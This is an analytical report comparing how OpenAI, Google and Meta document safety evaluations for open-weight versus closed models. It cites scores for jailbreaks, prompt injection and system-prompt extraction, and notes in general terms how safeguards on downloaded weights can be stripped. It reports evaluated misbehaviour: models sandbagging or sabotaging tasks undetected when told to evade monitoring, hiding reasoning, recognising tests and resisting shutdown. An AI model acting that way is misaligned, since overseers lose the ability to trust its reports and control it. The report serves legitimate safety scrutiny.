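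The gpt-oss card also omits the GPT-5 card's tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and for resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages, tool outputs and code. OpenAI does not say why. The GPT-5 card's image tests are missing too, but they would not apply to gpt-oss, which handles only text.

### Severe risks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI reports that the default gpt-oss-120b did not reach the indicative thresholds for High capability in any of these areas. OpenAI limited the hostile training to biology and cybersecurity because it saw a plausible chance of raising the model to High only in those two.

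Both documents use the same five tests of biological knowledge. In two of them, the models had to find errors in laboratory procedures:

- **ProtocolQA Open-Ended:** OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions from the existing ProtocolQA dataset into open-ended ones. Each question describes a published procedure that contains a serious error and the result of following it, and the models had to suggest a correction. All the models in both documents scored below the median PhD scientist.
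- **TroubleshootingBench:** PhD scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves and set three questions on each, which makes it harder for a model to rely on published answers. All the models in the gpt-oss card scored below 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts. gpt-5-thinking scored one percentage point above o3.

One multiple-choice test covers practical knowledge that people outside a field would struggle to find. Every model in both documents beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus answers (80%). On a set of virology questions, gpt-oss beat a human average of 40%, while the GPT-5 card gives the expert median as 22.1%. These baselines aren't directly comparable because the GPT-5 card uses a revised version of the test, in which a question can have several correct answers. OpenAI says it also ran the final version on gpt-oss,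 but it still describes the older baseline in the main text of the gpt-oss card.

Despite these similar patterns, the two models received different ratings. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology, the rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did not have definitive evidence that the model could do this and described it as "on the cusp". OpenAI chose the rating mainly to prepare for future updates that might increase the model's abilities.

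The biology tests give some grounds for the different ratings, since gpt-oss-120b did worse than o3 on most of them and gpt-5-thinking was roughly level with o3. But the gap in scores is small for such a large difference in consequences. OpenAI could be cautious with GPT-5 because a High rating meant adding safeguards to a service it controls. The same caution would probably have stopped the gpt-oss release, since OpenAI cannot make downloaded copies keep their safeguards. This doesn't show that the wish to release gpt-oss influenced its rating, but it would help to know how close to High OpenAI thought the model was. OpenAI's stated reason for caution also applies in part to open weights, because other people can train downloaded copies further even though OpenAI will not update them.

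OpenAI tested cybersecurity capabilities with more than 100 public hacking challenges and five simulated networks, and found both gpt-oss and the GPT-5 series below High. On the professional challenges, a copy of gpt-oss-120b with extra hacking training came within three percentage points of o3. On the simulated networks, gpt-oss solved nothing, even with hints. gpt-5-thinking occasionally solved two of the easier scenarios, but only with hints. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one scenario unaided in two of its 30 attempts.

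A score of zero after 30 attempts does not rule out a low success rate. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that can use a browser and other tools, failed a scenario in all 16 attempts in its original evaluation. When OpenAI ran 30 attempts for the GPT-5 card, it succeeded once. If a model succeeds once in 30 attempts on average, the chance that it fails every time is

(29/30)^16 ≈ 58% for 16 attempts

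(29/30)^30 ≈ 36% for 30 attempts

assuming that each attempt is independent. This matters more for an open-weight model, because an attacker who runs it privately can make as many attempts as their hardware allows.

To assess self-improvement, OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss could fix software faults, reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's staff, and replicate published AI research. The gpt-oss models scored only two percentage points below o4-mini on the staff code changes, but o3 and o4-mini remained the strongest overall. The GPT-5 card adds data-science competitions and paid freelance programming tasks. OpenAI doesn't explain why it left these tests out for gpt-oss, but their absence seems less serious than the lack of a deception test, since even GPT-5 did not reach High capability in this area.

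The formal finding covers gpt-oss-120b, so a judgment about gpt-oss-20b has to rest partly on the larger model. That seems reasonable for biology, since gpt-oss-20b scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1%. The two are much closer in programming, scoring 60.7% and 62.4% on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, so relying on the larger model's cyber rating to judge the smaller one leaves less margin for error.

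### Safeguards that other developers must add

The GPT-5 card covers a service as well as its models, with a section on the safeguards OpenAI added because of the High rating in biology. For gpt-oss, OpenAI warns that some developers and companies will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its products. It also tells them not to show users the models' chains of thought without filtering or summarizing them, because they can contain false statements and language that breaks OpenAI's policies.

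One of the simplest safeguards a developer can add is a system message, which gives the model standing instructions that should take priority over the user's. Overall, gpt-oss is weaker than o4-mini at following these instructions. When OpenAI tested whether users could extract a secret system message, gpt-oss-120b protected it 83.2% of the time, against 99.3% for o4-mini. When users tried to make the model say a forbidden phrase, gpt-oss-120b resisted in 78% of cases, gpt-oss-20b in 63.9% and o4-mini in 91.7%. In one test, gpt-oss-120b was better than o4-mini at protecting a password that the developer had given it.

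OpenAI acknowledges that, as a result, developers may find it harder to stop jailbreaks with a system message in gpt-oss than OpenAI does in o4-mini. It says more research is needed to explain the weakness, and points out that developers can fine-tune the models to resist attacks they encounter. That is an advantage of having the weights, but fine-tuning takes skill and money that a small company may lack. gpt-5-main also got worse at following this order of priority, and OpenAI promised a fix. OpenAI can fix that model for all ChatGPT users at once, but if it published corrected gpt-oss weights, each developer would have to adopt them.

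### From gpt-oss to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's flagship models have since risen quickly through its risk levels. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in cybersecurity and biology, but not in self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, was the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

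The documentation has also grown. In the gpt-oss card, the references start on page 31, while in the Astra system card, the chapter on severe risks starts on page 71. Before launch, OpenAI also described its cyber assessment of Astra and promised more detail in the system card. Some of the added material concerns risks that barely arose with gpt-oss. For example, OpenAI describes how it protects and monitors Astra inside the company, because its framework requires safeguards for a model this capable even before release. Other additions cover users under 18 and harmful actions by agents with access to other software.

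Some of the new tests would be useful for an open-weight model too. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used known jailbreaks and reported the average result. For Astra, OpenAI also used attackers that change their approach over several turns, and it counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. The difference can be large. Suppose a model resists 97.9% of attacks, which was gpt-oss-120b's result for non-violent crime, and an attacker makes 50 independent attempts. The chance that the model resists all of them is

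0.979^50 ≈ 35%

This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. But the result over many attempts is the more realistic measure for gpt-oss, because no provider can notice repeated attempts by someone running it at home and close their account. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests without the filters it uses in its products, and open weights also come without such filters.

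OpenAI's reporting on Astra's behaviour covers much more than the deception tests in the GPT-5 card. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Less favourably, Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes sabotage a task unnoticed. OpenAI published no comparable results for gpt-oss, although it avoided training that model's chain of thought directly, partly so that other developers could monitor it.

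These results do not show what OpenAI would publish for a new open-weight model today, because it does not appear to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. OpenAI also advises against comparing Astra's results directly with those in earlier cards because the tests and graders have changed, so the scores provide little evidence of progress since gpt-oss.

OpenAI also updates its flagship documents more actively than the gpt-oss card. Within four weeks of Astra's release, it clarified the limits of its alignment tests, corrected health scores after finding a configuration error, and added appendices on related models and a product. In April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5's release, it added a chapter on monitorability to the GPT-5 card. The web version of the gpt-oss card still has only its original date, with no change log at the top, but it contains a detail missing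 from the original PDF: in one biology test, OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get around the refusals of rival open models. This addition makes the comparison with those models easier to interpret.

### Inherited evidence: gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released two specialised descendants of gpt-oss on 29 October 2025. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, also open-weight, classify whether content breaks a written policy supplied to them. They could help other developers build the safeguards that OpenAI had left to them. In a test that gave credit only when a model classified the content correctly under several policies at once, the larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, against 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b.

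OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) contains no new tests of the three tracked categories. OpenAI reasons that its earlier work on the worst-case risks of gpt-oss also applies to these models, because it trained them from gpt-oss without additional biological or cybersecurity data. This is an inferred rating, but it is based on a parent model of the same size instead of a stronger model.

The reasoning is fairly convincing for these models. Anyone who wants to build a dangerous model can already start from gpt-oss, so gpt-oss-safeguard adds risk only if it is a better starting point. Training a model to apply content policies probably improves its biological or hacking skills much less than OpenAI's deliberate attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous did. If attackers have found better methods since August, they can use them on the original weights too.

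But training without biological or cyber data could still change a model's abilities in those areas. Better general reasoning could help with hacking even if the training contained no hacking tasks. The report's multilingual knowledge tests are a partial check on this. At the lowest reasoning setting, the average score of the 120b model rose from 74.1% to 78.1% and that of the 20b model from 67.0% to 72.2%, so the additional training changed more than policy classification. At the highest setting, the 120b model's score went from 81.3% to 80.9% and the 20b model's from 75.7% to 76.8%. Since OpenAI had used the highest setting in its worst-case work on gpt-oss, these small changes support its conclusion. However, a general knowledge test is a poor substitute for a biology or cyber test, and running even one of the existing biology or cyber tests on the new models would have been a more direct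 check.

The same argument would not support a refusal score. OpenAI seems to have recognized this, because it repeated the refusal, jailbreak and instruction tests on the new models even though it does not recommend them for chat. Both sizes did worse than their parent models in nine of the eleven Production Benchmarks categories, although OpenAI describes only "minor degradations in certain categories". The smaller model's score fell from 0.744 to 0.657 on requests about violent wrongdoing and from 0.661 to 0.439 on obeying a developer's instruction not to say a certain phrase, although OpenAI had not set out to weaken either behaviour.

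The argument also depends on how narrow the additional training was. If OpenAI gave gpt-oss a long round of general reasoning or programming training, the new model could become much better at cyberattacks even if the training included no cybersecurity data. The earlier worst-case results would then be a poor guide, and OpenAI would have to repeat the tests.

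## Google: Gemma compared with Gemini

Google says it evaluates its open-weight Gemma models as rigorously as its closed Gemini models, but it publishes detailed results only for Gemini. Its safety results for Gemma 4 are a few sentences long and include no numbers. OpenAI, by contrast, ran many of the same tests on gpt-oss and GPT-5 and published the scores for both.

The main documents on Gemma 4 are Google DeepMind's model card and the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which followed in July. They share much of their safety text. Google used research from Gemini 3 Pro in Gemma 4. Google says that Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contains more essential information than its earlier cards. The separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the newer Gemini 4 Argon has a 14-page model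 card and a 217-page safety report.

| Question | Gemma 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks have numerical results? | None | All five areas of the safety framework, some only in charts | Many areas, from everyday behaviour to severe risks |
| Which version did Google test? | The models without safety filters | Several versions during development; for some tests, a similar earlier version | The model without safeguards and, separately, the safeguards |
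| Is the method clear enough to interpret the result? | No: Google gives no test names, prompt counts or violation rates | Mostly: Google describes tasks, attempts and participants, but says little about its newest cyber tests | Partly: thezvi often could not tell what a score meant |
| Does Google explain the release decision? | Only in general terms: the benefits outweigh foreseeable risks | Yes: the model reached no critical capability level | Yes: Google could not rule out that the model was approaching three thresholds, and added safeguards |

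### Gemma 4's safety results

Google tested Gemma 4 against policies on child sexual abuse material, dangerous content (such as instructions for causing real-world harm), sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. It reports "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models in every category, with few unjustified refusals, and "minimal policy violations" from models of every size in response to text and images.

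An improvement over Gemma 3 is hard to interpret without knowing how often Gemma 3 broke the policies. The violation rate halves whether it falls from 10% of harmful requests to 5% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, but a developer building a homework app would want extra filters in the first case and might manage without them in the second. The word "minimal" suggests a low rate, but Google doesn't give the rate or the number of prompts used to measure it.

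Google ran these tests with its safety filters off, which was suitable because people who download Gemma also get it without those filters. But Google also publishes pre-trained versions of Gemma 4, which have not had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Google describes aligning its fine-tuned models with the policies, and neither document gives separate safety results for the pre-trained versions. Someone who wants an unrestricted model could start with a pre-trained version, which would have few refusals to remove.

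Neither document contains any chemical, biological, cyber or autonomy results. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* does include many other results, which show large capability gains over Gemma 3. On GPQA Diamond, the largest Gemma 4 model scored 84.3%, compared with 42.4% for the largest Gemma 3. Its rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, was 2150, up from 110. On a difficult set of tasks in a computer terminal, its score rose from 4% to 36%. None of these benchmarks tests hacking or weapons capabilities, but with gains this large, readers can infer little about Gemma 4's safety from evidence that Gemma 3 was safe.

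In the technical report, Google addresses severe risks in one sentence about balancing development speed with "targeted safety testing" while upholding its Frontier Safety Framework. It cites the framework's 2024 announcement, although the framework was on version 3.0 by the time Google released Gemma 4. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 two weeks later. The old citation may be an oversight, but it leaves readers unsure which thresholds, if any, Google applied to Gemma.

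Google's case for releasing the weights is similarly general. It says it shares models only when confident that the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks, but it doesn't list those risks or explain how it weighed them. It relies on technical limitations, education for developers and users, and ways to report misuse to counter malicious use. It also says it is committed to monitoring how people use its open models. Google could follow public reports and modified versions shared online, but it can't see what someone does with a private copy.

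### What changed since earlier Gemma models

Google released the first two generations of Gemma in 2024, followed by Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n in 2025. Google DeepMind now lists fifteen Gemma model cards, including two for ShieldGemma, models that developers can use to filter harmful content. Google says its approach to assessing Gemma 4 builds on the one it used for earlier generations, with changes to reflect the wider range of inputs the new models accept.

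Gemma 4 added abilities that raise new safety questions. It has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering, and Google promotes it for autonomous agents that use outside tools. Google checked whether people could follow the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro wrote out, and rated 99.98% of transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the model's answer. Google reports no such check for Gemma 4, nor any test of whether hidden instructions in a web page or email could hijack a Gemma agent.

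Google trained the 12-billion-parameter model from scratch with a different architecture and released it in June, two months after the others. Google's list still dates the Gemma 4 card to 2 April, although the copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, now covers the June model. The statement that all sizes produced few violations may therefore date from before the 12-billion-parameter model was available. Google repeats the statement in the July report, so it presumably applies to that model too, but a separate result would have confirmed this.

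### Gemini 3 Pro's results against the thresholds

Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro in four areas of severe risk. It also did an exploratory assessment of misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In each area, Google compared the results with critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google also uses lower alert thresholds to flag models that may reach a critical level before the next assessment. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

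| Risk area | Main result | Google's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate and occasionally usable answers, but generally too little detail or novelty to help attackers with low or medium resources significantly | Uplift Level 1 not reached |
| Cybersecurity | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges and none of 13 simulated full attacks | Alert threshold reached; Uplift Level 1 not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Changed people's views and behaviour more than non-AI material on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro | Exploratory Level 1 not reached |
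| AI research and development | Better than Gemini 2.5 models at some research tasks, but well below the alert threshold overall | Acceleration Level 1 and Automation Level 1 not reached |
| Misalignment | Solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges | Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2 not reached |

Google's cybersecurity conclusion depends on two sets of tests. The older set includes 12 hard tasks, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of these, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 3 Pro used an unintended shortcut in two cases, but Google's experts counted them as successes because they thought it could probably have solved those tasks properly. This took the model over the alert threshold. Google then relied on the newer set, which simulates whole attacks, to conclude that the model was still below the critical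 level.

Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted a single success as a solution, so 0 out of 13 is fairly good evidence that the model could not complete such attacks alone. But the critical level depends on how much the model would help an attacker, and a skilled person could still save a lot of time by giving it individual steps. Its results on the older tests suggest it would do many of these steps well. Google called its results on the newer set preliminary and said it hoped to report more detail.

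The CBRN conclusion is harder to compare with earlier ones because Google changed its framework. Google had found that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the CBRN alert threshold, and at first could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on some laboratory questions and showed no significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in complex virology procedures. Yet Google found Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold under a revised framework, which it considers better calibrated to real-world harm. The new standard may well be better, but a reader comparing only the conclusions could wrongly assume that the newer model knew less biology.

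Google DeepMind used evidence from human participants as well as question sets. Experts role-played attack scenarios, compared the model's help with what they could find on the web, and mostly found that the model saved time. Google also considered early results from a randomized trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with internet access alone. To study manipulation, it had 610 people either talk to a chatbot or read flashcards on the same topic, then measured whether they changed their opinions, donated to a cause or signed a petition.

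One weakness is that Google ran its full set of CBRN tests on a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google says the final version was not materially more capable, which it checked with limited extra tests. This is a reasonable way to handle late changes, and readers can judge it because Google disclosed it.

### Gemini 4 Argon and the smaller Gemini models

Google's conclusions about Argon were less reassuring. In the executive summary, which thezvi quotes, Google said it could not rule out that Argon was approaching critical capability levels for cyberattacks and biological information if used without safeguards. Nor could it rule this out for a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's potential to evade human oversight.

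Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has twelve pages on CBRN risks, seven on cyberattacks, fifteen on manipulation and eight on tests of the safeguards against misuse. Google also examined whether Argon recognized that it was being tested on CBRN questions and deliberately did badly. The company found that AI had automated some individual parts of its own research, but found no significant acceleration of the whole process.

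thezvi welcomes the length of the report but found it frustrating to read, because Google often focused on the wrong details. He also accuses Google of comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others so that Argon always comes out ahead. His clearest example is sycophancy. Google kept its description of the safeguards vague, citing trade secrets. So even a report of more than 200 pages can leave important results difficult to check, though a critic can at least identify specific problems in it. Gemma 4's few sentences offer much less to criticize.

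Google could also respond to Argon's results by restricting access. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google first offered the model to trusted cybersecurity defenders and planned to add paying customers before a wider release. Google could not have staged access to Gemma 4 in this way because the model was released as a public download.

Google does not document every closed model this thoroughly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the card for a smaller closed model, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on known limitations and acceptable use. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* likewise refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's evaluation approach and safety policies. Fortune (2025) reported that Google initially released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. The difference between Gemma and Gemini therefore probably comes partly from each model's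 place in Google's range, as well as from whether its weights are public. Still, the references for Gemini 3.1 Pro lead to a model with published severe-risk results, while Gemma 4's documents don't refer to any such results.

### The claim of equal evaluations

In the Gemma 4 model card, Google DeepMind says that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models". The technical report has almost the same sentence, but Google DeepMind's product page compares only infrastructure security.

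The published documents support a modest version of this claim. Google applies company-wide content policies to both model families and runs automated and human tests on them. But readers cannot confirm that Gemma 4 was tested with the same prompts as Gemini or had to meet the same standard. Google says in Argon's card that red-teaming results met its launch thresholds, but it mentions neither red-teaming nor launch thresholds in the safety sections of the Gemma documents. It also says outside specialists tested Gemini 3 Pro, whereas for Gemma 4 it mentions only internal teams.

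The claim is most doubtful for severe risks. Google ran its full suite of early warning tests on Gemini 3 Pro, covering all the areas in the table above. If it ran the same suite on Gemma 4, it has biological and cyber results that it chose not to publish. If it decided that Gemma 4 did not need those tests, the evaluations were not the same. The phrase "targeted safety testing" fits the second possibility slightly better, but it is too vague to settle the question. Google DeepMind also promises to publish full results only for its frontier models, which may not include Gemma.

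Google could instead have made a good case, in a single paragraph, for inferring Gemma 4's rating from Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 3 Pro reached no critical capability level, and those levels describe what a model can do without safeguards. Gemma 4 is a much smaller family built from the same research and is presumably weaker in every risk area, so it should be below those levels too. OpenAI and Meta have used similar inferred ratings.

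An explicit argument for Gemma's safety would have needed supporting evidence on cybersecurity. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cybersecurity, and Google kept safeguards in place as a precaution, but those safeguards don't come with Gemma's weights. An attacker could also train Gemma further on hacking, and Google reports no test of how much that would improve its hacking ability. Even so, an explicit argument with known gaps would be more useful than a general claim that the models were treated equally, because readers could see what the argument left out.

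### The scores Meta published for Gemma

Some of the missing biology results are public, but they come from a competitor. In the model card for its own open-weight Muse Glimmer, Meta reports that Gemma 4 31B scored 43.5% on VCT. It also gives Gemma's scores on five other chemical and biological tests:

- 75.8% on the ProtocolQA laboratory questions
- 85.9% on the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons
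- 80.5% on the chemistry questions in WMDP
- 50.6% on a test that Meta labels only MBCT
- 54.0% on a test that Meta labels only HPCT

Google gives no comparable figure for Gemma 4 in the model card or the technical report. It clearly could have produced one, because it ran VCT on Gemini 3 Pro and charted the scores alongside those of earlier Gemini models. Running the same questions on Gemma would have required few resources compared with a laboratory trial or a study of 610 people.

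Gemma's score of 43.5% does not show that it is dangerous. Meta gives no human score for comparison in its card. If Meta's questions and scoring were similar to those in OpenAI's GPT-5 card, where the expert median was 22.1%, Gemma did much better than a typical expert. But Google DeepMind cautions in its Gemini 3 Pro report that multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. For example, in other tests of Gemini 3 Pro, experts found that its accurate answers usually lacked the detail an attacker would need. Google has published no tests of that kind for Gemma.

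Meta also had a reason to include Gemma, because it wanted to show that Muse Glimmer added little to the risk from existing open models, and this is easier if a popular rival scores higher. Gemma scored highest on VCT among the three similarly sized models Meta compared. There is no sign that Meta ran the tests unfairly, and the larger open-weight Kimi K3 beat Gemma on all six tests. But Meta doesn't explain in the card how it counted questions that Gemma refused to answer. If it counted refusals as wrong answers, the scores could understate Gemma's knowledge. Google could check this more easily than Meta because it can test a version of Gemma trained not to refuse.

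Meta's other results for Gemma are more favorable. Attacks hidden in material that an agent reads succeeded against Gemma 25.6% of the time. On a privacy test, Gemma had a violation score of 12.1, where lower is better. It did best of the three similar-sized models on both tests, although its privacy score may partly reflect sharing less information overall. Both figures would be useful to a developer choosing a model for an email assistant, and Google could have benefited from publishing similar ones.

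## Meta: Llama, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open compared with Muse Spark

Meta wrote its most detailed safety report about Muse Spark while the model was still closed. Its card for Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model, is much shorter and takes two of its three severe-risk ratings from Muse Spark. Muse Spark Open is a harder case because Meta had judged the original Muse Spark "high risk" in chemistry and biology without safeguards, and several of the safeguards that reduced this risk work only on Meta's own service.

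### Llama, the open flagship

Before Muse, Meta's flagship model was open-weight, so Meta's fullest safety evidence was about weights that anyone could download. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports two studies of uplift, meaning the help a model gives someone beyond what they could find on the internet. In the cybersecurity study, 62 volunteers from Meta attempted hacking challenges, first with only the internet and then with Llama 3 405B as well. In the chemical and biological study, pairs of participants spent six hours planning a fictitious attack, some with only the internet and others with Llama 3 as well. Meta found no significant uplift in either study.

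These studies were closer to real misuse than multiple-choice questions are, because they measured what people achieved with the model's help. But they used Llama 3 as Meta released it. An attacker could have fine-tuned the weights on hacking or chemistry first, and Meta did not report testing a model altered in this way.

The Llama 4 model card of April 2025 contains much less evidence. Meta describes tests for chemical and biological weapons, child safety and cyberattacks, and concludes that the models do not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks, but it gives no scores for these risks. Llama 4 was Meta's open flagship, as Llama 3 had been, so neither its openness nor its place in Meta's range explains why Meta published less about it.

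### What Meta tested on Muse Spark

Muse Spark was Meta's first frontier model and its first without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking service, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 18. Some of the growth in Meta's documentation is therefore probably due to the model's greater capability.

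Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 2026, has 158 pages. It has more pages on behaviour than on any one of the severe risks.

| Subject | Pages (approximate) | What Meta examined |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risks | 19 | Scientific knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting, obstacles facing an attacker, refusals |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Hacking challenges, social engineering, refusals, insecure code |
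| Loss of control | 22 | AI research ability, deliberate underperformance, evasion of monitoring |
| Attacks on safeguards | 23 | Jailbreaks, misuse of agents, hidden instructions, unjustified refusals |
| Behaviour | 44 | Honesty, hallucination, sycophancy, scheming, values, personality |
| Content safety | 10 | Responses that break Meta's content rules |

The most important finding is that Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, released without safeguards, would materially contribute to one of the chemical or biological threat scenarios in its framework. Meta therefore rated the model "high risk". This was a cautious judgment, much like OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5 as High in biology, and did not require proof that the model would enable an attack. After adding safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model in its Meta AI assistant.

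Meta based the "high risk" rating on two kinds of test. One kind covers science with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as finding errors in laboratory procedures. On ProtocolQA, Muse Spark scored 87.3%, compared with 77.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 89.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other kind covers bottlenecks, the steps that usually stop or delay a real attacker. Here Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models:

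| Bottleneck tests | Muse Spark | Strongest open model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 |

So when Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk", at least one open model was already about as good at these steps.

In the summary tables, Meta reports Muse Spark's capability scores without removing any tendency to refuse. It left Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 out of the chemical and biological comparison because that model refused too many questions. If Muse Spark also refused some, its scores understate its knowledge. Any such understatement made little difference to the closed model's rating, since Meta reached the "high risk" finding anyway, but it matters more to someone using the same scores to judge an open-weight model.

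Meta rated Muse Spark "moderate or lower" in cybersecurity. The model solved 65.4% of CyBench hacking challenges on the first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark completed none of the ten simulated scenarios in CyScenarioBench.

Meta gave the same rating for loss of control, looking mainly at whether the model could make safety tests or automated monitoring unreliable. Muse Spark struggled to pursue a hidden objective without doing worse at its main task, and Meta found too little evidence to conclude that the model deliberately underperformed on dangerous-capability tests. Meta concedes that a model with good enough strategic skills could shape its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out. In a test of agentic misalignment, which covers behaviour such as resisting shutdown, Muse Spark scored 47.7, while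 GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before.

Muse Spark was also weaker than its best rivals against attackers that adapted over several turns. They obtained prohibited content in 44.6% of cases, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark did best of the four models against jailbreaks aimed at cyber misuse, which succeeded 9.0% of the time.

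It also did poorly on agent tests. It complied with 26.0% of harmful requests in AgentHarm, a test of harmful multi-step tasks, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Claude. Meta presents the agent tests as a baseline for the future, since most of them assume that an attacker can use tools a person has connected to the model, which Meta AI did not allow at the time. That restriction doesn't apply to open weights, because people who download a model can connect it to any tools.

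### Which safeguards come with the weights

Meta attributes Muse Spark's refusals in high-risk areas to filtered pre-training data, safety training and guardrails around the model. Meta also monitors how people use the service. If Meta published the model's weights, only some of these protections would come with them.

| Safeguard | Present in a downloaded copy? | How an attacker could get around it |
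|---|---|---|
| Filtering of pre-training data | Yes | Train the model on the missing material |
| Safety training, including refusals | Yes | Fine-tune the model to comply |
| Guardrails around the model | No | Run the model without them |
| Detection of persistent malicious use | No | Use a private copy |
| Long-term monitoring of possible threat actors | No | Use a private copy |
| Monitoring for cyber misuse | No | Use a private copy |
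| Fixes for newly found jailbreaks | Only if Meta issues new weights | Keep the old copy |

Filtering is probably the hardest of these to reverse, since an attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it. Removing refusals is easier because the model already has the knowledge. But filtering did not keep Muse Spark below the "high risk" level, so it would not have been enough on its own to meet Meta's framework.

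Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark refused 98% of requests on one bioweapons test. Meta notes that it ran the refusal tests on the deployed system, so this figure includes any contribution from safeguards outside the weights. It does not show how often the model would refuse when run on its own.

Meta does report separate results for the model and Meta AI in one area, jailbreaks aimed at cyber misuse. These succeeded 9.0% of the time against the model and 8.2% against Meta AI, so nearly all the resistance came from the model and would remain in an unmodified copy. An external team of human testers also found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI before launch.

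### Muse Glimmer's card

Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from Muse Spark, runs on a good home computer. The download page for the model's compressed versions recorded more than 136,000 downloads in a month.

| Question | Muse Spark report | Muse Glimmer card |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks have numerical results? | All three severe-risk areas, attacks on safeguards and behaviour | Six chemical and biological tests, one privacy test and one test of hidden instructions |
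| Which version did Meta test? | The model as it was for the main capability scores; the deployed system for refusals | The model with filters for common uses; for the severe-risk tests, Meta does not say how it handled refusals |
| Is the method clear enough to interpret the result? | Mostly: Meta describes its set-up and gives confidence intervals and refusal rates for cyber tests | Partly: Meta refers readers to the Muse Spark report for the chemical and biological tests |
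| Does Meta explain the release decision? | Yes: safeguards reduced a "high risk" to "moderate or lower" | Yes, briefly: Glimmer is weaker than Muse Spark and about as capable as other open models of its size |

Meta did more severe-risk work on Glimmer than its framework required. Although the model fell outside the "Frontier AI" category, Meta says it assessed the risks "as a matter of prudence". The card gives the scope decision, the scores behind one of the ratings and the model used for comparison. That is more than Google published about severe risks for Gemma 4.

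The card is weakest on ordinary refusals. Meta lists content safety first among the four risks it evaluated Glimmer for, but doesn't report how often the model refuses harmful requests or breaks content rules. OpenAI published such scores for gpt-oss, but a company choosing between the two models for a public chatbot would have little to compare them with.

Meta says it tested common uses of Glimmer with "those safeguards", which filter requests and responses, but it does not name the filters. The Llama 4 card has almost the same sentence but names Meta's Purple Llama safeguards. Meta's list of released files for Glimmer contains no filter, so a developer who downloads only those files would get less protection than Meta had in these tests. Meta does recommend adding guardrails, including human confirmation before an agent does something irreversible.

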